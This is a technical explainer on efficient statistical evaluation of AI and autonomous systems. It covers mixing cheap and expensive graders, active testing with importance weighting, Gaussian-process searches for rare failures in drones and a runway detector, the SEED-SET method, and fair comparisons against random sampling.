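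The weak rater grades every answer, and the strong rater also grades each one with probability π. When both grade an answer, the tester takes the difference between the two grades, divides it by π, and adds it to the weak grade. Dividing by π compensates for the answers that the strong rater never saw, so the final average is unbiased even if the weak rater is poor. The variance per answer is

Var(H) − MSE + MSE/π

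where H is the strong rater's grade and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two raters' grades. With a lower π, the tester can afford more answers, but each one adds more noise. If the weak rater is accurate enough to be useful, the best compromise is

π = √( (weak cost / strong cost) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) )

For example, suppose a strong grade costs $1 and a weak one costs 1 cent. If half the answers deserve a pass, Var(H) is 0.25, and if the weak rater is wrong 5% of the time, the MSE is 0.05. The best π is then 5%. A budget of $100 pays for weak grades on 1,667 answers and strong grades on about 83 of them, which gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Spending the $100 on strong grades alone would give a standard error of 5 points. The mixed method could match that for about $29.

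The weak rater is worth using only if it is fairly accurate. In this example, if it were wrong more than 24.75% of the time, the formula would send every answer to the strong rater anyway.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing the answers. If each answer cost another $1 to produce, the best π would rise to about 50%, and the mixed method would need 91% of the budget that strong grading alone would need. The mixed method therefore suits short chatbot answers much better than long agent tasks or robot trials.

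The tester can save more by sending the strong rater the answers that the weak rater is most likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that π, the probability of sending an answer to the strong rater, should be proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error on that answer. Above a threshold, every answer goes to the strong rater. If the weak rater gives an accurate pass probability g, its expected squared error is g(1 − g), so an answer with a pass probability of 50% is about five times as likely to go to the strong rater as one with 99%. This rule is meant to minimise the variance of an average rather than maximise EIG, but the two aims agree when the tester's belief about the average is roughly Gaussian, because the entropy of that belief then depends only on its variance.

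One experiment estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a dataset of head-to-head comparisons between language models. The strong rater was the majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a small Gemma 3 model trained to predict those votes. Comparisons between other models provided the data for setting π. The active method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that strong grading alone needed. On a subset containing only the answers that the weak rater was most and least sure about, it needed about 50%. Both raters were language models, so these savings apply to reproducing Gemini's judgments, which may differ from people's.

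Another experiment used human grades of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. Angelopoulos and colleagues had the strong rater grade the first 200 answers and used those grades to set π for the rest. Varying π between answers worked only slightly better than keeping it fixed, because the weak rater's estimated uncertainty was similar for most answers. An ideal version that used the weak rater's actual errors often did much better, even on datasets where varying π from estimated uncertainty gained little. A tester without good uncertainty estimates can still use a fixed π, which beat strong grading alone in all of their experiments.

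## What changes when the tester is searching for failures?

A rare failure hardly affects an average score, so a tester can estimate the average well without seeing the failure. But to fix the failure before the system goes into use, she has to find it.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails one test in 1,000. The chance that 300 random tests all pass is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. A tester needs 2,995 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one minute per test, this takes about 50 hours and finds only about three failures on average.

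Choosing tests carefully helps the tester find failures only if the failures follow a pattern. If a drone misses its landing pad once in 1,000 attempts whatever the conditions, no choice of tests will help. If it misses only in strong crosswinds, a few tests in strong crosswinds will reveal the problem. It also helps if the outcome is a measurement instead of a pass or a fail. If the drone must land within 1 metre of the centre of the pad, a landing 0.9 metres off is a pass, but it suggests that slightly harder conditions would cause a failure.

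Choosing tests by expected information gain doesn't necessarily find failures. If the tester wants to learn how the drone behaves in all conditions, a test can be very informative just because nobody has tried anything like it, even if the drone will almost certainly pass.

### Gaussian processes

Testers who use simulators to search for failures often use a Gaussian process as the surrogate model. It treats the system's scores in any set of scenarios as jointly Gaussian, with scores in similar scenarios more strongly correlated. A formula called the *kernel* sets the correlation. One simple kernel gives the scores in two scenarios a correlation of exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance between the scenarios and ℓ is a length scale that the tester chooses or fits to the data.

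Before any tests, suppose the tester expects a landing error of 0.5 metres in any wind, with a standard deviation of 0.4. She then tests a 10-knot crosswind and measures an error of 0.9 metres. If ρ is the correlation between this test and another scenario, and the measurement has no noise, her new prediction for that scenario is

mean = 0.5 + ρ × (0.9 − 0.5)

standard deviation = 0.4 × √(1 − ρ²)

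With a length scale of 10 knots, the correlation with a 12-knot wind is 0.82, so the prediction there rises to 0.83 metres and its standard deviation falls to 0.23 metres. The correlation with a 30-knot wind is only 0.14, so the prediction there hardly changes. With more results, the same calculation uses matrices, and computation grows with the cube of the number of results.

The measured error of 0.9 appears in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the standard deviation. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) notes that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the tests were, not on their results. A tester who maximises EIG with a fixed kernel and constant noise will therefore run the same tests on a drone that never fails as on one that fails half the time. Refitting the length scale after each result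 would make the choice of tests depend a little on the results, but it wouldn't direct the tester towards failures.

### Three rules for choosing a scenario

Suppose the tester has run more landings and is now considering three scenarios. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

| Scenario | Predicted error (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Chance of failure | EIG (bits) | EIG plus severity | Boundary score |
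|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind at night | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2% | 2.04 | 2.24 | −0.02 |
| Moderate crosswind | 0.95 | 0.20 | 40% | 1.16 | 2.11 | 0.34 |
| Strong crosswind | 1.60 | 0.15 | over 99.9% | 0.85 | 2.45 | −0.31 |

A tester who maximizes only information gain, calculated with the Gaussian formula from earlier, ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²), picks the night landing. The tester knows least about that scenario, but the drone has only a 2% chance of failing in it.

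Adding expected severity to the EIG changes which test the tester chooses. Here severity is the predicted error, and she counts each metre as worth one bit. She starts with the strong crosswind, where she expects the worst landing. If the landing goes as predicted, the EIG of a repeat falls to 0.38 bits and its total score to 1.98, so she tries the night landing next. If she scored tests by severity alone, she would keep choosing the strong crosswind. At less than about 0.85 bits per metre, she would have started with the night landing.

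The boundary score is for a tester who wants to know where passing turns into failing. It comes from the *straddle* rule:

score = 1.96 × standard deviation − |predicted error − limit|

This score is high when a prediction is uncertain and close to the limit, so the moderate crosswind scores highest. A negative score means the tester is already at least 97.5% sure which side of the limit the scenario is on. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) uses this rule to learn when a robot's skills will work. It points out that learning a boundary is a different objective from learning every value well or finding the highest one.

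The tester could also keep using EIG but change its target. If she only wants to know whether the drone would fail in a given scenario, the EIG can't exceed the entropy of that yes-or-no answer. This limit is 0.97 bits for the moderate crosswind, 0.16 for the night landing and almost zero for the strong crosswind. She would then pick the moderate crosswind using EIG as well.

### Mapping the boundary

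The straddle rule relies on the Gaussian process being roughly right near the boundary, but smooth kernels blur sudden changes, and systems can fail suddenly. Betti and colleagues tried the rule on simulations of physical and biological systems whose outcomes jump from one value to another. One was a genetic switch with four adjustable parameters. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that were correct with the share of actual positives the model found, and has a maximum of 1. With 250 simulations, the Gaussian process methods did not reach 0.95 in any of the repeated runs.

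Models that predicted only which side of the boundary a point was on did much better, but they can fail in another way. A common rule is to test the points closest to the current estimate of the boundary, which tends to produce clusters of similar tests. On a wavy boundary, this rule missed whole stretches, and its largest error in the boundary's position was greater than with random sampling. Betti and colleagues got better results by spreading new tests along the estimated boundary, but they acknowledge that their method might still miss a second, separate failure region.

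*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by using three rules to choose tests in each round. One explores where the surrogate is uncertain, one refines the boundary, and one samples from regions where the surrogate predicts failure. All three give extra weight to conditions the system is likely to meet in use. Each test only passes or fails, so the Gaussian process predicts the log-odds of failure, which the method converts into a probability.

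The rules were tested separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, one less likely to occur in use than the other. Each version got 90 tests and five repeats. Coverage measures how well the tests fill the space, with a maximum of 1.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Coverage | Error in estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.23 | 4% |
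| Boundary | 41% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.07 | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 0.14 | 4% |

Boundary refinement without exploration tends to concentrate on the first failure region it finds, which explains the 94% error. Failure sampling found the most failures, but its tests covered little of the space. The combination estimated the failure probability about as well as exploration alone but found nearly seven times as many failures. It also found the failure most likely to occur in use.

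Moss and colleagues used the same method to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. In a flight simulator, they varied the aircraft's angle of approach and distance from the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests. Random sampling of typical approaches would have found about six misses, because the estimated failure probability in normal use was 0.58%.

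Much of that difference may come from testing unusual approaches rather than from adaptive choice. On the artificial problem whose failure region is modelled on the runway detector's, 34% of tests drawn uniformly from the whole space failed, compared with 58.5% of adaptively chosen tests. Adaptive choice had a much larger advantage on the two-squares problem, where 5% of uniform tests and 48% of adaptive tests failed.

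### SEED-SET

In the drone and runway examples, a formula defines what counts as a failure. Sometimes the tester has no such formula, because whether an outcome is bad depends on somebody's values. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, extend the search to these cases. Their method uses two Gaussian processes:

- The *outcome model* predicts measured outcomes from the settings of a scenario. For a power grid, the settings say where to install equipment such as solar inverters and batteries, and the outcomes include cost and the grid's resilience to faults.
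- The *preference model* predicts how much a stakeholder would prefer those outcomes. It gives each set of outcomes a score, but the stakeholder never has to state one. She only compares two sets of outcomes and says which she prefers.

Splitting the problem this way makes the preference easier to learn, because a scenario on the larger grid has 40 settings but the stakeholder judges only four measured outcomes. The outcome model can also learn from the simulator's measurements, which carry more information than a choice between two options.

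In the preference model, the stakeholder usually picks the outcome with the higher score but sometimes makes mistakes. In the simplest version, the probability that she prefers the first outcome is Φ(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first score is higher by 2, the probability is about 98%.

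OpenAI's language model GPT-4o stands in for the stakeholder. Its prompt describes the task, gives the measured outcomes of two scenarios, and states in words what the stakeholder cares about. The model chooses between the scenarios by answering 1 or 2. In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, Parashar explains that people become tired and inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

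In each round, the method chooses two scenarios, simulates both, asks the language model to compare their outcomes, and updates both Gaussian processes. Its acquisition function adds three terms:

V(x) = I(g(x); y) + E_y[ I(h(y); z) ] + E_y[ h(y) ]

Here x is the pair of scenarios, g is the outcome model, y is the measured outcomes, h is the preference model, and z is the answer to the comparison.

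The term I(g(x); y) is the expected information gain about the system's outcomes. According to the project's explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, it is the Gaussian formula summed over the metrics. It is high for scenarios whose outcomes are hard to predict.

The term I(h(y); z) is the expected information gain about the stakeholder's preferences. Suppose the preference model assigns equal probability to the first outcome being better by 2 and the second being better by 2. The answer would then carry about 0.84 bits. If the model assigns probability 1 to the two outcomes being equally good, the answer carries no information, like the result of test C. The outcomes aren't known before the simulation, so the method averages this gain over the outcome model's predictions.

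The last term, h(y), is the expected preference, which directs the search towards scenarios that match the stakeholder's stated criterion. When Parashar and colleagues want difficult scenarios, they tell the language model to prefer more damage, so this term can serve the same purpose as severity in the drone example.

The formula adds information to preference without weights, so one nat of information counts the same as one unit of preference, which may not suit every task. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) develop a general version with adjustable weights. They tried different fixed weights on three simulated monitoring problems, including locating the source of a chemical leak. The best weight on information was 0.1 for one problem, 0 for another and 5 for the third.

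### The power grid and the fire

Parashar and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. On power grids with 5 and 30 junctions, they measured cost, resilience, how evenly voltage was distributed, and how well the equipment served priority areas such as rural ones. They prompted GPT-4o to put priority areas first and cost second, and to ignore the other two.

SEED-SET found scenarios with higher preference scores than four other methods did on both grids. One method chose settings uniformly at random. Another used a single Gaussian process to predict preferences directly from the settings. The other two used support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, to learn which scenario of a pair the stakeholder would prefer. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small grid but failed on the large one, where it had to learn preferences from 40 settings per scenario.

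The comparison with a support vector machine method may be unfair. That method had a setting that balanced exploration against optimisation. Parashar and colleagues report its results with the setting at 0.3, although they found that 0 gave fast and efficient optimisation.

In the fire-rescue test, a simulated drone flies a fixed route over burning buildings and decides whether to spray each one with fire retardant or keep exploring. A scenario has 30 settings, such as the position of a gas station and the density of trees, but only nine affect the outcome. The metrics were chemical damage from the retardant, damage from untreated fires, and the risk of the fire spreading. The goal given in the prompt was to find scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of spread. SEED-SET again scored higher than every baseline.

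Parashar and colleagues also tested parts of the acquisition function separately on the fire problem. The two information terms without the preference term did worse than the preference term alone, and all three together did best. Parashar and colleagues describe the improvement over preference alone as incremental, and they attribute the poor result for information alone to inefficient exploration of a large space in which the best scenarios occupy a small volume. For this kind of search, most of the benefit came from testing scenarios where the model predicted the desired outcomes, and information gain added a little.

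*Pragmatic Curiosity* reports the same trade-off in a drug-discovery test that sought active molecules from different chemical families. The combined rule found 9.75 new families on average, while a purely goal-directed rule found 2. A third method found more active molecules, but from fewer families. A tester who wants varied failures should similarly give less credit for a failure that closely resembles one she has already found.

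### Twice as many of what?

The paper claims up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines and 1.25 times the coverage. The project's explainer defines an optimal case as one in the top tenth by preference score. MIT News describes the result as "more than twice as many", which is stronger than the paper's "up to".

Parashar and colleagues had no true preferences to check against, so they wrote the scoring functions by hand. For the grid, the score is priority minus half the cost. This doesn't quite match their prompt, in which they told GPT-4o to consider cost only if the two priority scores were within 0.5 of each other. Under that rule, a scenario with a priority of 5 and a cost of 10 ranks above one with a priority of 4 and a cost of 2, even though its score is lower. As a check, they had GPT-4o compare the chosen grid scenarios in pairs and ranked the scenarios from its answers.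 The trends roughly matched those in the handwritten scores, but this check didn't test whether the scores agree with people's preferences.

A high score on the grid means that the equipment serves priority areas well at low cost, so the search was also looking for good allocations rather than failures. A tester looking for unfair allocations would have to reverse the criterion. The settings of each scenario are the allocation itself, rather than a situation in which an AI system has to choose one.

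The fire test does look for harm, but its score adds chemical damage to the risk of spread and leaves out damage from fires the drone failed to treat. The risk of spread is calculated from the distances between buildings, so a scenario with closer buildings can score higher whatever the drone does.

The coverage claim also depends on a questionable measure. The fire test bases coverage on the standard deviation of the chosen settings. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1, tests spread evenly over the range have a standard deviation of 0.29, while tests split evenly between the two ends have 0.5. A method can therefore get a higher coverage score than random sampling by testing only the extremes. If the measure includes all 30 settings, variation in the 21 that have no effect also raises the score.

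Small changes to GPT-4o's role seem to make little difference. Parashar and colleagues varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the answers and the choice of language model, and the average score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. However, all the prompts expressed essentially the same criterion. An experiment with real travel data gave more mixed results. The language model used examples from 12 people to pick out scenarios whose travellers would probably fly. The average party size was close to that of real air passengers, but the average wait was 87% longer. The researchers attribute the longer waits to the simulator, which produced long waits too often.

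SEED-SET also assumes that the tester knows the full range of scenarios and every relevant metric before she starts, and that the stakeholder's preferences don't change. MIT News quotes the senior researcher, Chuchu Fan, as wanting to discover "unknown unknowns". The method can find an unexpected combination of settings that causes a harm it measures, but not a kind of harm that none of its metrics captures, because such a harm doesn't affect any of the three terms.

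Even within those limits, nobody has yet shown that the chosen scenarios help people judge a system. According to MIT News, the researchers still need a user study to see whether the scenarios improve real decisions.

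## How is a fair score computed from tests that were not chosen at random?

A tester who searches for failures finds many of them. The runway detector failed 57% of the tests in its adaptive search, while its estimated failure rate in normal use was 0.58%. Statisticians call this distortion of the pass rate *selection bias*. Any rule that favours some tests over others can cause it, including one that maximises information.

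### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. A model passes 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which makes 76 + 10 = 86 passes, so its true pass rate is 86%. A tester who runs only the hard questions sees a pass rate of 50%.

She can correct the score by predicting the results of the tests she didn't run. If her surrogate model gives each of the 80 easy questions a 95% chance of a pass, she adds 76 expected passes to the 10 she saw and gets 86%. But this score depends on the surrogate's accuracy. If it predicted 85% instead, she would report 78%, and running the hard questions again wouldn't fix the error.

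The alternative is *importance weighting*. The evaluator draws tests at random with known, unequal probabilities, then gives less weight to the results of tests that were more likely to be drawn.

### Reweighting the results

Say half of her draws go to easy questions and half to hard ones. Random sampling would have split them 80% to 20%, so each easy result gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each hard result gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In general, a test that she draws with probability q from a pool of N gets the weight 1/(Nq). The weighted passes average

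0.5 × 1.6 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.86

This removes the bias but adds a lot of noise. The variance of a single draw is 0.516, compared with 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120 for random sampling, so she would need more than four times as many tests to get the same precision. The variance is higher because most passes come from easy questions, while she draws so many hard ones.

It's a good way to count fails, though, because 10 of the 14 fails come from hard questions. If she uses the same draws and weights but averages the weighted fails and subtracts the result from 1, the variance per draw drops to 0.084.

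### Starting from the predictions

A tester can also combine the two repairs, by starting from the surrogate's predictions and using the test results to correct them. This is the approach of Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Each draw gives the estimate

average prediction + (result − prediction) / (Nq)

where the average covers the whole pool and the second term covers only the question she drew. The final score is the mean of these estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct cheap grades in the same way, and here too the score is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

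With half the draws going to hard questions, and correct predictions of 95% and 50%, the possible draws look like this:

| Draw | Probability | Weighted pass | Prediction plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, pass | 47.5% | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Easy question, fail | 2.5% | 0 | −0.66 |
| Hard question, pass | 25% | 0.4 | 1.06 |
| Hard question, fail | 25% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.86 | 0.86 |
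| Variance | | 0.516 | 0.081 |

An easy pass is what the surrogate expected, so it hardly moves the estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, when the predictions are correct, the best probabilities for drawing questions are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a question's result. This is 0.5 for a hard question and 0.22 for an easy one, so each hard question should be drawn 2.3 times as often as each easy one. Hard questions then make up 36% of the draws.

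| Method | Variance per draw | Tests needed to match 100 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, ordinary pass rate | 0.120 | 100 |
| Half hard questions, weighted passes | 0.516 | 429 |
| Random draws, corrected predictions | 0.088 | 73 |
| Best draws, corrected predictions | 0.075 | 63 |

The surrogate's predictions save 27 tests out of 100, and choosing the draws well saves about 10 more. If all questions had the same standard deviation, random draws would be best, so choosing them would save nothing.

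These figures assume that the surrogate is right and that the tester draws with replacement, so the same question can come up twice. Repeats are rare if the pool is much larger than the sample, but with only 100 questions they waste many of the draws. With 63 draws, the best method has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for an ordinary random sample of 63 different questions.

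### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a reweighting method that never draws the same test twice. The paper applies it to image classifiers, where the main expense of a test is often paying a person for the correct label. The classifier's own answers cost little, so the tester first collects them for the whole pool. She wants to know the average *loss*, a number that is higher the more wrong an answer is. She draws each image with a probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate predicts for it.

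Images leave the pool once the tester has drawn them, which complicates the weights. If she will label M of the N images, the result of draw number m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 )

where q is the probability that she gave this image among those still in the pool. The formula is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE), by Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth. With random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight equals 1. The weights also equal 1 if she labels the whole pool. If she labels only a small part of it, they are close to the 1/(Nq) of the simpler method.

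If she knew every loss in advance, she would need only one draw. She could make each image's chance of being drawn proportional to its loss. An image with twice the average loss would then be twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling and would get a weight of one half, so every draw would give exactly the average loss.

This rule can be much less useful when only expected losses are known. In the earlier pool of easy and hard questions, with a loss of 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, drawing in proportion to the chance of a fail gives a variance of 0.120, the same as random sampling. Drawing in proportion to the square root of that chance gives 0.083. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing in proportion to the root-mean-square loss, which for pass/fail outcomes is this square root.

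In the 2021 experiments, active testing nevertheless matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on two simpler image sets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Each pool had 1,000 images, and the surrogate was an ensemble of 5 to 10 networks similar to the one under test. The reduction in labels was similar for estimates of CIFAR-10 accuracy, a pass/fail measure. Sampling without repeats and giving every image a minimum probability of being chosen may have helped there.

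Kossen and colleagues also found that the surrogate has to differ from the system under test. In an experiment with only 250 training images, a network used as its own surrogate did worse than random sampling because it couldn't predict its own confident mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate.

Choosing images by mutual information, which here is the EIG about the model's parameters, did worse than choosing them by total uncertainty about the outcome. Like test C, an image as ambiguous as a coin flip has zero EIG, but the loss on it still counts towards the average.

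### Letting the surrogate give the score

A year later, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) used the other repair in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. Their method uses the labels only to improve the surrogate. When labeling ends, the surrogate predicts the loss on every image in the pool, and the score is the average of those predictions.

The rule for choosing images is a modified form of BALD that multiplies the surprise of each possible outcome by its loss, so disagreement about an image counts only to the extent that it affects the final score.

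In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits from 2,000 examples that contained no sevens, and the tester then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits of all kinds. The new rule selected many sevens at first, then other digits once the surrogate had learned how badly the network did on sevens. Drawing by expected loss kept selecting sevens, and the surrogate stopped improving on other digits. The surrogate's estimate was more accurate than those from LURE or random sampling.

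In another experiment, each method could use up to 50 labels from a pool of 2,000 images. The surrogate had already learned from 40,000 similar images, so Kossen and colleagues didn't update it during the test. Its score therefore used no test labels, but was still more accurate than LURE's. That accuracy depends on the test images resembling the training images. In the experiment with the missing sevens, both methods did poorly when the surrogate was never updated.

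### Language models

Retraining a large surrogate after every label would take a great deal of computation for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoid this by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and using it as a fixed surrogate. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with up to 400 labels.

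At the median, LURE's squared error was 32% lower than random sampling's, so a tester would need about 47% more random labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Computing the score from the surrogate's predictions usually did worse than LURE here, because a small surrogate's mistakes directly affect the result.

Wrong labels made active testing do badly when the larger model served as the surrogate in a test of itself on film reviews. A strong surrogate predicts low losses on clear sentences, so active testing rarely draws them. If one of them has the wrong label, the model appears to have made a serious mistake, and the large weight for a rare draw magnifies it. Removing the 136 sentences with the highest losses, about two thirds of which had wrong labels, solved the problem.

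Most AI benchmarks already have correct answers, so the main expense is running the system rather than getting the answers. Berrada and colleagues also tested this case, using a small model's losses to choose which questions to run on the large one. This method beat random sampling on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth.

Wu and colleagues designed their method for this kind of benchmark. Their surrogate describes each model and each question by a list of numbers and predicts a pass when the two lists match well, much like IRT with several abilities instead of one. They trained it on 2,200 older models from a public leaderboard and tested the method on 2,200 newer ones. Early draws favour the questions that reveal most about the new model, and later draws follow the √(p(1 − p)) rule.

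With 1,500 of the 12,000 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the method gave a confidence interval as narrow as uniform sampling would give with 7,515. That is a fivefold gain, compared with 1.6-fold in the pool of easy and hard questions. However, according to the paper's formula, its uniform sampling runs each question independently with a fixed probability and divides the number of passes by the planned number of tests, not the actual number. For a model that passes 40% of questions, this estimate has 1.67 times the variance of an ordinary pass rate, so the gain over an ordinary random sample would be closer to threefold than fivefold. The gain over the strongest of several simpler methods was 1.8 to 2.4 times.

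Results from earlier models on the same benchmark are essential. When the surrogate had to use results from a different benchmark instead, the gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that used the same surrogate but went through the questions in a fixed order, deciding at each one whether to run it. Their full method gave narrower intervals on small budgets, but this version matched or beat it on larger ones. This suggests the surrogate's predictions mattered more than the freedom to pick any question next.

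Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that the choice of tests matters more. They add a second model's predictions to LURE, with a setting for how much those predictions count. At the best setting, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between LURE's estimate and the correction from the predictions. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the variance roughly in half.

They compared the methods on four numerical datasets and two image sets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repeats. Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on both image sets, probably because the surrogate predicted losses poorly. Adding the second model's predictions beat random sampling everywhere except at one setting on one image set, where the two were about equal. Part of the improvement came from choosing labels to suit the new estimator, since the same predictions with random draws did worse.

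### Always running the top test

With many of the acquisition functions in earlier sections, the tester always runs the test with the highest score. Reweighting can't correct the results, because every other test has probability q = 0 of being drawn, and the weight 1/(Nq) is undefined when q is 0. If the easy questions are never asked, no weight on the hard ones can show how the model does on the easy ones. Picking at random from the five most informative questions, as one of the adaptive language-model tests does, isn't enough either, because every other question still has no chance of being selected.

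A deterministic rule can choose the tests if the score comes from the surrogate, as in the 2022 method. Adaptive IRT tests also do not need reweighting, because they report an estimated ability instead of a pass rate.

Otherwise the tester can mix in some random tests. Suppose she draws 10% of her tests from the whole pool and the other 90% only from the hard questions. Easy questions then make up 8% of the draws and have a weight of 10, and the weighted score is unbiased again. But its variance per draw is 6.9, 57 times that of random sampling. She would do better to discard the targeted draws and use only the random tenth, which gives a variance of 1.2 per test run, counting the discarded ones. Starting from correct predictions lowers the variance to 0.39, still more than three times that of random sampling.

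A small random share is enough for an unbiased score, but a precise score also requires milder targeting. In the 2021 experiments, Kossen and colleagues never let an image's probability fall below a fifth of what random sampling would give it. Wu and colleagues make 5% of their draws uniform by default, so no weight can exceed 20. The tester also has to record each test's probability when it is drawn, because the probabilities change as the surrogate learns.

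### Margins of error

The usual standard error doesn't apply to weighted results, because each draw depends on the results before it. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. After 100 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true squared error about 94% of the time in most settings. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that resampling treats the draws as independent, and derive intervals that account for the dependence, both for LURE and for their own method.

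Those intervals, like the ones from Wu and colleagues, rely on an approximation that improves as the number of tests grows. In their experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. A simple guarantee that holds for any number of tests would be useless here, because with 1,200 tests it gives a margin of plus or minus 157 percentage points.

The intervals also assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. If she checks the interval after every result and stops when she likes it, the interval may miss the true score more often than it should. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out this problem and constructs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when she stops.

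## Does it beat random sampling?

Unlike a random sample, an adaptive test needs calibration data, a surrogate model and often a correction to the score. It is therefore worth using only if it gives a smaller error for the same money. Many published comparisons can't establish whether it does, because they don't use the best form of random sampling.

### A fair comparison

The most common disadvantage for random sampling in these comparisons is how it is scored. The random sample is scored by its plain pass rate, while the adaptive test is scored with a statistical model fitted to results from many earlier systems. If the adaptive test wins, its advantage may come from the model rather than the choice of tests, as it mostly did in Hofmann and colleagues' rankings.

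*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks. A baseline that picked questions at random and used a regression to predict the missing results beat most of the existing methods, including ones that select their questions carefully.

Choosing questions can still beat random sampling when every method uses a good predictor. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) fitted the same kind of regression to each of the question lists chosen by several methods. This improved the older methods a lot. The best results came from a rule that picks questions whose results have high mutual information with the full score and low mutual information with the questions already on the list. With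 30 earlier models to learn from, this rule had lower errors than random questions with a regression, but it performed poorly with very few earlier models.

That rule is close to choosing questions by EIG. If the earlier models serve as the prior, the mutual information between a question's result and the full score is the EIG of asking that question first. But the rule isn't adaptive, because it fixes the whole list before the new model runs.

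The budget should also include calibration. Running ten agents on a whole benchmark to find its most useful fifth takes as much testing as running 50 agents on a random fifth each.

The systems under test must not be used for calibration. Ideally, closely related systems shouldn't be either, since two agents built on the same model tend to fail the same tasks. The comparison also needs many repetitions, because one random sample can be accurate by luck. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), for example, repeats its analysis over 20 random splits of the models, each with 55 for calibration and 10 for testing.

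A tester without a surrogate can do better than plain random sampling. In the earlier pool of 80 easy and 20 hard questions, she could draw exactly 80% of her sample from the easy ones and 20% from the hard ones. This saves 27 tests out of 100, as many as the surrogate's predictions saved, and she only has to know which questions are hard. An adaptive method should beat this *stratified* sample too.

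### What theory allows

In the ideal case, adaptive choice needs far fewer tests than random sampling. Suppose a benchmark has 1,023 tasks in order of difficulty, and an agent passes every task up to some point and fails every task after it. That point could be in any of 1,024 places. The middle task has an EIG of 1 bit, and its result rules out half of them. Each later test halves what remains, so ten tests find the point exactly. In general, finding one of N possible points takes about log₂ N tests.

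A tester who picks tasks at random has to test both tasks next to that point, which takes about 680 tests on average. After ten random tests, she would still have about 170 places to consider.

Real agents are noisy, which removes most of this advantage. Choosing tests better increases the Fisher information per test, which is at most 0.25 units in the Rasch model, but the standard error still shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests.

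The saving depends on the pool of tasks. If the agent's pass probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, a random task provides 1/6 of a unit on average and the best task provides 1/4. Random sampling then needs 1.5 times as many tests, whether the tester wants a rough estimate or a precise one. If nine tasks in ten have a pass probability of 1% or 99% and the rest have 50%, random sampling needs about seven times as many.

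Matching task difficulty exactly to the model's ability adds little. Ndzomga points out that a task's information falls to half its maximum only when the pass probability reaches about 15% or 85%. So if all tasks have the same discrimination, the ideal task is at most twice as informative as any task between those limits. The gain can be larger when discrimination varies, and it shrinks as good tasks run out.

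One exception is a faulty grader that reverses 10% of results, regardless of task difficulty. Each test can still provide up to 0.531 bits, so finding one of 1,024 places takes at least 19 tests on average, far fewer than random sampling needs. The large saving disappears when the noise comes from the agent itself and its pass rate declines gradually as tasks get harder.

### An agent that keeps changing

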